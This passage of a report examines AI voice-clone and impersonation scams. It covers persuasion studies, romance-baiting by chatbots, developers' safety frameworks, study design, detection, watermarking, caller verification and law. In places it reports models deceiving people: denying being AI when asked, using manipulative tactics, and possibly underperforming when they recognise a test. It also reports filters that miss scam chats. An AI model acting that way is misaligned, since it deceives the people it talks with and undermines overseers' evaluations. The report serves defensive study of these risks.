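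On the phone, the AI would also lose most of its advantage in speed. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think, whereas people commonly speak at around 150 words a minute and can't follow much faster speech. The slowed-down AI is therefore the better guide to what a model could add to a voice clone. It still matched the coached debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, so a scammer who argues poorly could gain a lot from using such a model.

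The fourth experiment came closer to a scam because it involved real money. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. Giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity is still very different from withdrawing savings for a relative's bail.

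When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. This fading offers little protection against a scammer, who needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the money has gone. A griefbot could renew its influence every day, but the experiments didn't test the effect of repeated conversations with the same persuader.

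All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. If a close relationship counts for more than a good argument, a real grandson could out-persuade an AI that speaks as itself, but an AI that passes for the grandson would also benefit from the relationship.

A family-emergency scam also relies more on fear and guilt than on facts. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and used a language model to check its replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when the instructions gave Gemini only a hidden goal. Gemini was often no more persuasive when told to use the tactics than when given only the goal.

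Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, but this doesn't show that fear fails in scam calls. Gemini may have used fear when someone was already resisting, and a warning about a government policy can't frighten people as much as a crying relative can.

### Trust built through conversation

Romance-baiting scammers befriend or court a victim by text for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 people from a university community and its networks texted two partners they thought were human, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university staff member with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was software running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models.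 Both partners used invented identities, so the software had to earn trust without imitating a real person.

Participants trusted the software more than they trusted the human partners (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The software persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Of the 22 participants, ten installed the app the software recommended and four installed the one the human recommended. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who followed the human also followed the software, and 0.18 if none did. Only if all four did is it below the usual 0.05 threshold. The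 software recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred one app. The human partners were also doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, while Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and, in many cases, are under pressure from captors.

The software made some serious mistakes without being exposed. It forgot one participant's name and sometimes introduced itself again, but people accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. Another participant asked the supposed friend whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. These excuses worked much like the story of an ill researcher in Wenger and colleagues' Zoom experiment. Software imitating a grandson would have less room for such mistakes, because the grandfather knows what his grandson should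 remember. But the grandfather may also be more willing than a new friend to forgive a strange remark.

Trust can also come from a model's record of good advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with an adviser and answer again. In one experiment, people sided with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

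People learned to distrust a bad AI adviser only when they saw the correct answers. With that feedback, they followed an always-correct model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-correct one. Griefbot users rarely get such feedback. If a simulated grandmother advises someone to take a job in another city, nobody can check what the real one would have said.

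### One person's style and memories

In Wellyanto and colleagues' chat test, acquaintances picked the real author over the software in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to show whether a model can pass for a particular person. If acquaintances really can pick the right person 65% of the time, as they did there, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the copies are improving, if the judges know the person equally well each time.

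A stronger model might also use what it knows about the person it is talking to, though the evidence that this makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a study of 77,000 people in which tailoring had little effect, and another in which a tailored GPT-4 out-persuaded humans. In the paper's own experiment, 407 people decided whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Depending on the version, it explained its points through the person's job, studies or hobbies, used a warm tone, did both, or did neither.

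In Yazan and colleagues' study, the plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each reduced persuasion when used alone, but combining them recovered much of the loss. The assistant announced its tailoring, saying it would explain things "based on your background", whereas a relative would mention shared memories without announcing it. Shared memories also differ from tailoring because, in an impersonation, they are evidence of who is speaking. The man in McAfee's report caught his caller by asking about a grandmother who had been dead for years. A model with access to the family's history would have passed his test, but good writing without that information would not have been enough.

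### Scale

The case for automation is clearest in romance-baiting, where most of the work is writing messages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% only made first contact and built trust, following scripts. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages.

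None of them described a scam that ran from start to finish without people. They said trafficked workers still cost less than a model, which fits Heiding and colleagues' figures for phone scams. Gangs also left the final step, getting the money, to senior staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

Impersonating relatives is harder to scale than inventing a girlfriend, because a gang can use one invented persona on thousands of people, while a clone of one grandson is useful only against those who know him. The gang also needs a recording of him and some knowledge of his family. Software that collected these details automatically would make each attempt less work, but the scam-centre interviews concern invented personas, so they aren't evidence of how far such automation has gone.

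### How AI companies treat the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, covers three tracked categories and no longer includes persuasion among them. It also doesn't list persuasion among its examples of "research categories", which are risks OpenAI was still studying. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

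Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. Of the three measures, the limits on political campaigning do not apply to a call about bail. Investigations can stop a scammer, but usually only after the scammer has reached some victims.

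In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses it, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

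Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict security for such models, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and partly because society can defend itself against it.

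A model could make family-emergency calls noticeably more effective and still fall short of this threshold. The FBI put losses from distress scams at about $5 million in 2025, so even a several-fold increase would probably not count as severe harm under the framework. Focusing on larger harms is reasonable for a company worried about catastrophes, but a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe if scammers use it.

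The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which form the basis of Google DeepMind's manipulation testing, used only text. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company will next study audio, video, images and models that act as agents. Adding audio won't by itself test the effect of a familiar voice, because an assistant's stock voice isn't the voice of anyone the listener knows.

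Testing one company's model at a time can also miss the risk from combining products. The ViKing caller used a language model from OpenAI and voices from ElevenLabs. Testing each product alone would not show how persuasive they were together.

None of the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Gressel, Akbulut, Jones, Yazan and their colleagues had the model impersonate someone the participant knew. The seven-pair phone study used a familiar voice but had no control group. Kuch and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar voices but didn't ask listeners to do anything.

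### A test with two voices and two kinds of dialogue

Researchers could measure the combined effect of a familiar voice and a capable model by recruiting pairs of relatives and cloning the voice of one member of each pair, with that person's consent. They would give the other member, the target, a card with a code on it and promise a £10 bonus for keeping the code private. Some days later, a synthetic voice would phone the target from an unknown number, claim to be the relative and ask for the code. The researchers would eventually pay every target the bonus, so nobody would lose money by revealing the code.

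Half the targets hear a clone of their own relative's voice. The other half hear a clone of the voice of a stranger of the same sex and a similar age and accent. Each clone can serve in both groups, as a relative to one target and a stranger to another, so neither group hears better clones. In both groups the speaker claims to be the target's relative, so only the voice differs.

Within each half, some targets hear a script written by a person, with prepared answers to likely questions. The others talk with a language model that leads the conversation and writes each reply. Both versions start from the same facts, use the same voice software and have the same time limit. The table gives invented compliance rates (the share of targets who read out the code).

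| Who leads the dialogue | Stranger's voice | Relative's voice | Familiarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written script | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Language model | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The familiarity effect, F, is the difference in compliance between the two voices:

F = p(relative's voice) − p(stranger's voice)

The interaction, I, is the change in that difference when the model leads:

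I = F(model) − F(script) = 20 − 10 = 10 points

With these numbers, the relative's voice adds 10 points to the script, and the model adds 5 points to the stranger's voice. If the two effects simply added up, 30% of people would comply when a model spoke in a relative's voice. The table has 40%, so the interaction is 10 points.

The interaction could also be negative, because a model that talks freely gives the target longer to notice flaws in the clone and might mention a holiday that never happened. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows why researchers need all four groups. Someone who had tested only the plain, tailored and warm assistants would have wrongly expected the warm and tailored one to do worst.

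The researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or in odds. Suppose the relative's voice raised compliance from 5% to 10% with the script and from 20% to 35% with the model. In percentage points, the voice's effect would be three times as large with the model as with the script (15 versus 5), but in both cases the voice would roughly double the odds of compliance.

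To find out how many people the experiment needs, take the two rates for the human-written script, p₁ = 0.25 and p₂ = 0.15. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Putting in the rates gives

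n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 247

or about 250 people per group. All four groups would need 1,000 pairs, since a target who has had one such call will be suspicious of the next.

Even 1,000 pairs would be too few to measure the interaction in the table. Chance variation in all four groups adds to its uncertainty, so detecting an interaction of 10 points with 80% power would take about 560 people per group, or 2,240 pairs in total. With 250 per group, the study could reliably detect only an interaction of about 15 points or more. A laboratory with a smaller budget would do better to measure the familiarity effect with one kind of dialogue than to run all four groups, because it might mistake a noisy result for evidence that the model made no difference.

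### Consent and debriefing

The targets have to consent without learning enough to spoil the test. Jones and colleagues told people on the consent form that the study involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow. A similar form for the phone experiment could say that researchers may contact people in misleading ways during the next two months.

Such a warning would probably make targets more careful than ordinary people, as warnings seem to have done in the ViKing study. It could also shrink the familiarity effect. If compliance fell to 5% for the relative's voice and 3% for the stranger's, the study would need about 1,500 people per group instead of 250. A smaller study might then find no effect only because participants expected a trick.

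An ethics board might also not approve the calls. The board that approved the romance-scam experiment accepted deception partly because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people often can't be sure who they are talking to. But people expect to know who is speaking when they hear their own son's voice. The son would also have to keep the experiment secret from his parent for weeks. Families willing to do this may trust one another more than most, or be more interested in technology, and either could change the result.

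Gressel and colleagues screened people for distress, checked messages twice a day and set rules for stopping early. They reported no harm, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." In the phone experiment, a target might feel foolish or doubt the next real call from the relative. Researchers could reduce these risks by having the relative attend the debriefing and deleting the clone afterwards.

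Debriefing needs to correct false beliefs as well as apologise for them. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, investment funds and food supplements for their experiments, so they gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure they understood what was false.

People's answers after a debriefing are poor evidence of whether they were fooled. Once participants in the romance-scam experiment learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Yet nearly all of those who had doubts during the week had concluded that they were talking to a human. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. Researchers running the phone experiment should therefore ask targets what they thought of the caller before revealing anything. They should start with an open question such as "How did the call go?", because asking whether the voice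 seemed fake would plant the idea.

Using a harmless request also means the experiment would measure the effect of a familiar voice only on calm people, since reading out a code doesn't frighten anyone. The effect on frightened people could be larger or smaller. Fear might make them rely more on a voice they recognise, or it might make them obey so readily that a stranger's voice works just as well.

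### Refusal tests and simulated victims

It is much cheaper to ask a model to impersonate someone and count how often it refuses. In one such test, Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a human, then asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" In 300 attempts, no model identified itself as an AI.

Refusal tests measure a model's safeguards, not how persuasive it would be without them. A company could report a high refusal rate for a model that would be very persuasive if someone bypassed its safeguards. Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. A model may refuse to help deceive a grandfather but agree to write an apologetic grandson's lines for a play, even though the same lines could serve both purposes. Compliance isn't always a failure either, since a griefbot has to speak as a particular person to work.

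A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Evaluation awareness could also make a model's refusal rate higher in tests than in ordinary use.

Filters that check messages for signs of abuse raise a similar difficulty. In tests on generated conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting ones, according to Gressel and colleagues. The tax scams contained threats, while the early stages of romance-baiting looked like friendly chat. A message from a supposed grandson asking how his grandfather's knee is would look just as innocent, so a company that tested its filter only on threatening scams would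 greatly overestimate how well it worked.

Researchers can also have one model play the scammer and another play the victim, which harms nobody and allows thousands of trials in an afternoon. However, Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in generated dialogues than in conversations with real participants, probably because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. A company relying on the generated dialogues would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people, and it still wouldn't have known whether the tactics worked.

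Simulated victims are even less suitable for measuring the effect of familiarity. A developer can write "this is your grandson's voice" into a model's instructions, but the model hasn't known him for twenty years and has no memory of how he sounds when upset. Its answer would reflect what people write about such calls, which could differ greatly from what they do during one. Simulations could still help researchers prepare the phone experiment, for example by showing whether a caller model threatens people or asks for more than the code, so that researchers can catch this before it calls any participants.

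## Provenance, detection and personal verification

The scam on the grandfather begins when someone gives a voice-cloning service a recording of his grandson. The service could refuse to copy the voice without the grandson's consent, or mark the audio as synthetic. The phone network could check the caller's number, and software could warn the grandfather during the call. He could also hang up and ring his grandson. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards closely, but there is hardly any experimental evidence for the simplest ones.

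### Consent checks at cloning services

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a 2025 assessment by an American consumer organisation, found that four of six popular services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to an NBC News story carried by NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed, while Resemble AI required a live recording, which the testers got past by playing an old one. Resemble told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards".

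Only Descript's check was somewhat effective. It required a recording of a specific consent statement, which a clip from social media is very unlikely to contain. But a voice clone made on another service could read the statement aloud, so the effectiveness of Descript's check depends partly on its competitors' checks.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes similar tests of Speechify. The testers needed only an email address to open an account. Speechify showed them a script for the speaker to read but accepted recordings of other words. It then asked them to tick a box. Speechify also had no working filter on what the voices could say, and its cloned and ready-made voices read out several known scam scripts. In one, a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 bail and begs their grandmother not to tell the parents. The federation, an advocacy group, filed the complaint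 with the FTC and state attorneys general in July 2026.

Speechify does not appear to have replied in public, but seventeen days after the date on the complaint, Speechify (2026) announced a stricter check for voice cloning through its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its voices. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, anyone creating a clone through the API since 23 September has had to send a recording of the speaker reading a phrase that Speechify has just issued. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares the transcript with the phrase and rejects the recording if the voice isn't the one to be cloned. Each phrase works once and soon expires.

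That fixes the fault the testers found, at least for the API. The announcement doesn't cover Speechify Studio, the web product where the testers did their most detailed cloning. Voices that customers had already cloned still work. The company calls cloning without such a check "a safety liability", but hasn't linked the change to the complaint.

Even perfect consent checks at every company would not prevent all misuse, because anyone can download models such as Qwen3-TTS and run them on their own computer without a check. Checks probably work better against careless or impulsive misuse than against organised gangs.

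Nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse the checks prevent. In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and other companies to ask about it (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone existed. She also asked how often it succeeds in blocking "no-go voices", a list of public figures whom users may not clone. Such a list might have stopped the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, but it would not protect a private person like the grandson.

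### Signed records and watermarks

A service that makes a clone can still label it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a program saves an audio file, it attaches a record of which tool made the file and whether AI generated it. The program also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the sound, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid and the file is unchanged, so a forger can't rewrite the record to say that a clone came from a phone's microphone without being detected. ElevenLabs says it is adding these records to its audio, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

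An audio file stores its provenance record alongside the sound, but a phone call transmits only the sound, so if a scammer plays a signed clip over the phone, the listener doesn't receive the signature. Many programs also discard these records when they convert or upload a file, and others never write them. A missing record is therefore little evidence that a recording is fake, since most genuine recordings don't have one either.

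A watermark avoids this problem by putting the label into the sound itself. AudioSeal, a well-known system, uses two neural networks trained together. One adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the other learns to find it after compression, filtering or noise. According to *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the pattern carries 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different labels.

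Phone calls degrade audio watermarks. A traditional call carries 8,000 samples of sound per second, which can represent only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so any part of the watermark above that is lost. The call also passes through a codec, software that saves bandwidth by discarding details listeners won't miss. Designers prefer to hide watermarks in those same details. Rabhi and colleagues write that AudioSeal is unsuitable for live calls because it works on one-second clips at 16,000 samples per second and needs to process them offline.

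*SoK* (2025) rebuilt nine watermarking schemes from public code and found that none survived every kind of distortion tested. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested newer codecs that use a neural network to compress and reconstruct speech. After four rounds through one of these codecs, AudioSeal's detector found its watermark in only 11.2% of clips. The paper's own system, DeltaMark, detected its watermark in 89.3% but recovered the full hidden message only 24.6% of the time. Four rounds is harsher than an ordinary call, but the result shows that a clip can still sound like speech after losing its watermark.

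Even an intact watermark helps only someone who can check it. Speechify has a free public tool, built to comply with a California law, that shows whether a clip contains Speechify's watermark. The grandfather has no clip to upload while he is on the phone. If he had recorded the call and the tool found nothing, he would learn only that the voice probably didn't come from Speechify. Watermarks are more useful to investigators and social media sites, which work with files and have time to check them.

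### Checking the caller's number

Caller-ID authentication is meant to stop scammers from displaying a number that isn't theirs. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that puts a call on the network signs a statement rating how much it can confirm about the call. An A rating means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number. A B rating means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C rating means it knows only where the call entered its network.

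The system could help most when a clone appears to call from the grandson's number, because the grandfather would have good reason to believe the call. But Rabhi and colleagues say it hasn't meaningfully reduced spoofing. Calls often lose their signatures when they cross older equipment, and the arrangements for checking signatures don't extend worldwide. Robocalls still make up 25% of B-rated calls and 33% of C-rated ones.

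A scammer also doesn't have to spoof a number. He can call from one he has legitimately rented and say that the police took his phone. The network would correctly give the call an A, because the rating applies to the number and not the person speaking. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Edwards and others in which a green "Verified Number" label made people more willing to trust a call. The label didn't indicate what the caller wanted, so it could help a scammer who has a legitimate number.

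### Automatic detection of cloned voices

Detection software works by finding traces that speech generators leave in the sound. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, note that phone codecs, echo and streaming often blur or remove those traces. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested this by running three standard test collections through seven neural codecs. Accuracy fell sharply, even for detectors that were otherwise reliable. The most fragile detectors had been trained on compressed real speech as a stand-in for fakes. They had learned to treat compression as a sign of forgery, which is a serious fault in a tool for phone calls, where all speech is compressed.

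Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tried 30 combinations of codec and data loss, and its detector consistently beat existing ones. But published rankings can be a poor guide to performance on a phone line. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a company's detector, reports that it ranked first on a benchmark run by the firm Podonos. Podonos has also released telephone-quality versions of the same 4,524 clips, but as of November 2026 nobody had published results on them.

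An accurate detector would still produce mostly false alarms if it screened every call. Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both cloned and genuine voices. (The first number is invented, since nobody knows the true rate.) In a million calls there are 100 clones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the other 999,900 calls, which is 49,995. The chance that any one alarm is genuine is

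95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

or about one in 500. People who had heard 499 false alarms would reasonably ignore the next one. To make half of the alarms genuine while still catching 95 clones, the detector could wrongly flag only about one real call in 10,500.

Screening fewer calls makes alarms much more reliable. If the software listened only to calls from unknown numbers in which someone asks for money, and one in 100 of those used a clone, about one in six of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. That might justify a brief pause, but hardly cutting off the call. Some honest callers also use synthetic voices, including people who have lost the ability to speak, so a detector could correctly identify a voice as artificial and still raise a false alarm about fraud.

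### Proving that a caller is genuine

Some researchers give real callers a way to prove who they are instead of trying to detect fakes. In one such system, CallShield, a grandfather's phone and his grandson's would share a secret key that the family sets up in advance. During a call, the grandfather's phone sends a random challenge. The grandson's phone combines it with the key to compute a reply, and the grandfather's phone does the same calculation to check that the results match. An eavesdropper learns nothing reusable, because the next call has a different challenge. The phones hide these messages in the speech as a watermark, at 25 bits per second, so the system needs no internet connection or help from the phone company.

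Rabhi and colleagues tested the system on simulated phone audio. It authenticated 99.2% of genuine callers on clean audio and over 95% under common distortions, and accepted no attackers who lacked the key. The check took 63 seconds on average, which is a long time to listen to a distressed relative without knowing whether the call is genuine. Because the system identifies the phone rather than the person, a thief with a relative's unlocked phone might pass, and the real relative would fail if calling from a borrowed one.

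Hao and colleagues' app uses the caller's facial movements as proof that the speech is live. It plays ultrasound from the phone's speaker, picks up the echoes from the mouth, jaw and cheeks, and uses them to watermark the outgoing speech. A played recording has no matching mouth movements, even if someone mimes along to it. The researchers collected data from 22 speakers on eight models of phone and report that the app adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay. The watermark survives a standard landline codec but weakens under heavy compression.

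Both people need the software for either system to work. Until most families have it, most calls will lack proof, and the grandfather will have no reason to find a call without it suspicious.

### Warnings during a call

Scam warnings can also be based on what the caller says, regardless of whether the voice is real. Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings on 72 people, half of them legally blind. They phoned participants without notice and played an automated scam message about interest rates or social security that told them to press one. Before the message, one group heard no warning, another heard a short warning, and a third heard a longer warning that explained the trick. The short warning began, "This call is likely a scam. Hang up immediately".

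The study's results can't show that the warnings work, although the researchers concluded that they do. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, so there was nothing for a warning to prevent. The only two people who pressed it had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. If the three groups were equal in size, 24 people heard no warning, and zero out of 24 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 12%. Participants did say they found the longer warnings helpful.

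The longer warnings also rely on rules that honest callers never break. For example, participants heard that government agencies never ask for social security numbers by phone. A feature Google previewed for Android phones in 2024 similarly warns users that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. Families have no such rule, because real grandsons sometimes call from a police station and ask for money.

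In *ScriptMind*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI alerts that follow a conversation as it develops. They trained a language model on 571 Korean scam calls in which criminals posed as prosecutors, to predict what the scammer would say next. 98 people listened to a simulated call of this kind and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked about their finances, and a third got the model's predictions throughout.

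| Stage of the call | No alert | Single warning | Continuous AI alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The three groups differed significantly only in the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024), and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five stages. Continuous alerts did only slightly better than a single well-timed warning. Participants knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer. Kim and colleagues also measured suspicion rather than payment, and a suspicious person may still pay. They note that scammers can exploit a warning, for instance by answering it with forged court documents.

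The ViKing role-play is still the best evidence that warnings change behaviour, though its participants heard the warnings before the call, when they were calm.

Public education also tries to reach people before scammers do. ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes an Australian project that developed information cards, online tools and workshop guides about voice scams. Its researchers found that people often learn about AI best through libraries, community centres and others they already trust. They also argue that shame keeps victims quiet, so other people can't learn from them. These findings are useful for deciding how to deliver advice, but the centre gives no figures on whether people who received it became harder to scam.

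### Calling back, codewords and payment delays

The usual advice is to hang up and call the relative on a number you already know. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reports that the FTC repeated this advice in a November alert. It works because spoofing changes the number on a grandfather's screen but doesn't redirect calls made to that number. When he dials it, his real grandson's phone rings, however good the voice clone was. A criminal could defeat the check only by taking over the grandson's phone or number, which is far more work than copying his voice.

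No experiment has measured how many frightened people call back or how much money calling back saves, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal ended as soon as she phoned her daughter. Gary Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son happened to call him, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Both cases show that contact with the real person can end the deception, but neither victim made that contact early on. Schildhorn told senators that he was in "action mode". Advice to call back has to work for people in that state of mind, and sometimes the relative won't answer.

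A family codeword is a way to check a caller's identity without making a second call. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, told Axios that he recommends one, and the ADM+S Centre and CyberSec24 also recommend it. Participants in the seven-pair cloning experiment favoured codewords too. But nobody has tested whether families remember a codeword months later or whether a terrified parent thinks to ask for it. An impostor could claim to be too shaken to remember the codeword, and a real grandson with concussion might say the same.

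A spoken codeword also lacks the main strength of CallShield's key, which is that it never leaves the phone. Anyone who hears the word can use it later, and a flustered grandfather might reveal it himself by asking, "Is it still *marmalade*?" Families would do better to treat a wrong answer as a reason to call back than as proof of fraud, and to change the word after each use. Researchers could test codewords fairly simply by asking half of a group of families to agree on one, waiting six months, and counting how many people ask for it during a harmless test call.

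Payment delays would protect people who never become suspicious. If the company that handled Del Mastro's first $2,000 had held it until the next day, the scam would probably have failed before the money reached Mexico. That is a guess from one case, and no trial has tested delays against cloned-voice calls. Delays also wouldn't stop victims from handing over cash or reading out gift card numbers over the phone, and they would hold up money for real emergencies. CyberSec24 advises people who have already paid to ask the payment company at once whether it can stop the transfer, which is possible only if the money hasn't been sent on.

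### Labels on a copy known to be artificial

The woman chatting with her simulated grandmother already knows it is an AI, so she would learn nothing new from a detector or an "AI-generated" label. The simulation affects her because it resembles her grandmother. In the investment game, telling players that their partner was an AI didn't noticeably reduce their trust.

A label might still weaken the effect a little. If mourners discount familiarity when reminded of its source, as people did in the experiment by Weisbuch and colleagues, a reminder mid-conversation could weaken it more than a notice at the start. None of the griefbot studies compared the same conversation with and without a label.

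A more specific label could tell users something they don't already know. The woman whose AI grandmother mentioned a scarf, for example, couldn't tell whether the program had invented it. A griefbot could mark each statement as a recording, a fact supplied by the family or a guess by the model. These labels would apply the idea behind C2PA to sentences instead of files, and they might keep an invented memory from passing as a real one. They could also spoil the conversation the user came for, which gives companies little reason to offer them.

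Ordinary labels matter more once a recreation spreads beyond the people who asked for it. People could easily forward the Suharto video without the caption that identified it as AI-made. A signed record or a watermark might have stayed with the video, as long as the sharing apps didn't strip it out.

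## Laws and rules on impersonating the living and the dead

Tricking a grandfather into paying fake bail was a crime long before anyone could clone a voice. The US wire fraud statute sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for schemes to get money over a phone line by false pretences, and prosecutors don't have to prove how the caller produced the voice. Newer rules deal with AI directly, and some protect people other than the fraud victim.

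### Protecting the person deceived

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. With few exceptions, the Act forbids calling a mobile phone with an artificial voice unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is a real emergency. Even one call can break this rule, and the person called can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing such suits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, but a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial" well.

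The FCC issued its ruling less than three weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, paid a magician $150 to make the recording. As Barrington and colleagues recount, Kramer was fined $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, was fined $1 million. The FCC penalized both for caller-ID violations rather than voice cloning. Kramer had displayed somebody else's number, and Lingo had given the calls an A rating, the highest in the caller-ID system, without good grounds.

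New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. He said afterwards that he wouldn't pay the FCC's fine, which the government can collect only by suing him. Lingo had already agreed to pay its own fine, and a phone company is much easier to penalise than the person who hired it because it needs to stay in business.

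The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. Such impersonation was already illegal, but the rule also lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds for victims.

When the FTC finalised the rule, it proposed extending it to cover impersonation of individuals, such as a grandson. It also asked whether to penalise companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, impersonators are using to harm consumers. The agency appears not to have adopted either change, since in mid-2026 the FTC (2026) still described the rule as covering impersonation of government agencies and businesses. It had brought a dozen actions under the rule, and none of the cases it listed involved a fake relative. It had obtained over $70 million for consumers, about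 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

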